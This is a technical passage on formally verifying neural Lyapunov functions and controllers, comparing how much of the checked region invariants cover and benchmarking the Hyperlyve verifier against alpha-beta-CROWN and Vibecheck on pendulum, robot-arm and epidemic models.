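An invariant may cover only part of the verified region. For the pendulum, the checked square had an area of 576. On average, the invariant covered 23% of it for the best type of function, but only 4% for the worst. The best type limits how much faster V can grow in one direction than in another. This keeps the set V(s) ≤ c rounder, so it can fill more of the square before touching an edge.

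The proofs also leave out a small area around the target, where V has so little room to decrease that even slightly loose bounds make the check fail. This omission matters for proving that the pendulum settles exactly at the target. For safety, it is enough to show separately that the system cannot jump from this area out of the invariant.

An engineer may not need a neural Lyapunov function. After Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended the checked region on the path-following task, a simple quadratic function gave the largest invariant sets. On average, their area was more than twice that of the sets from the best neural type.

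### Up to ten state variables

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies Lyapunov functions V that are ReLU networks. The verifier first lists all the linear pieces of the network. Within each piece the gradient of V is constant, so only the equations of motion remain nonlinear. The verifier then uses linear bounds, tightened with linear programs, to check whether V decreases throughout the piece. It can process the pieces in parallel.

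The table compares this with checking the whole region at once, using the two best tools from the 2026 verification competition. All the Lyapunov functions are valid, and the times are in seconds with a limit of one hour:

| System | State variables | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
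| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | Timed out | Timed out | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 15.5 | Timed out | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 | Timed out | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 | Timed out | 3.4 |
| Epidemic models | 7 to 10 | Timed out | Timed out | 3.2–3.3 |

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor without a GPU, while the other tools had a data-centre GPU. Its advantage came from identifying the network's pieces exactly, as a MILP does through its binary variables, and using fast bounds for everything else.

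The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how long these checks take. The robot arm has fewer state variables than most of the epidemic models, but its Lyapunov function took over 40 times as long to check. That function had 42 neurons and about 3,000 pieces, while those for the epidemic models had only 24 hidden neurons and at most 256 pieces. The epidemic models also have no controller.

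Functions that are almost valid can be especially hard to reject. One candidate for the robot arm had a violation in only one piece. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck timed out.

Verification is still hard in the worst case when it uses certificates. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier.

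Hyperlyve also requires the controlled system to be smooth, which rules out ReLU controllers. Both of its neural controllers use tanh. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow ReLU controllers, but their controllers output a continuous force or steering command instead of picking from a list of actions.

A certificate check for controllers like those of Bacci and colleagues would have to handle each action separately. For every box and action, a MILP could maximise V(s′) − V(s) subject to the network choosing that action, the same constraint the 2021 method uses when it computes successors. With 10,000 boxes and two actions, this would take 20,000 MILPs, or about 17 minutes on one processor core at 50 milliseconds each. Running linear bounds first would reduce the number of MILPs.
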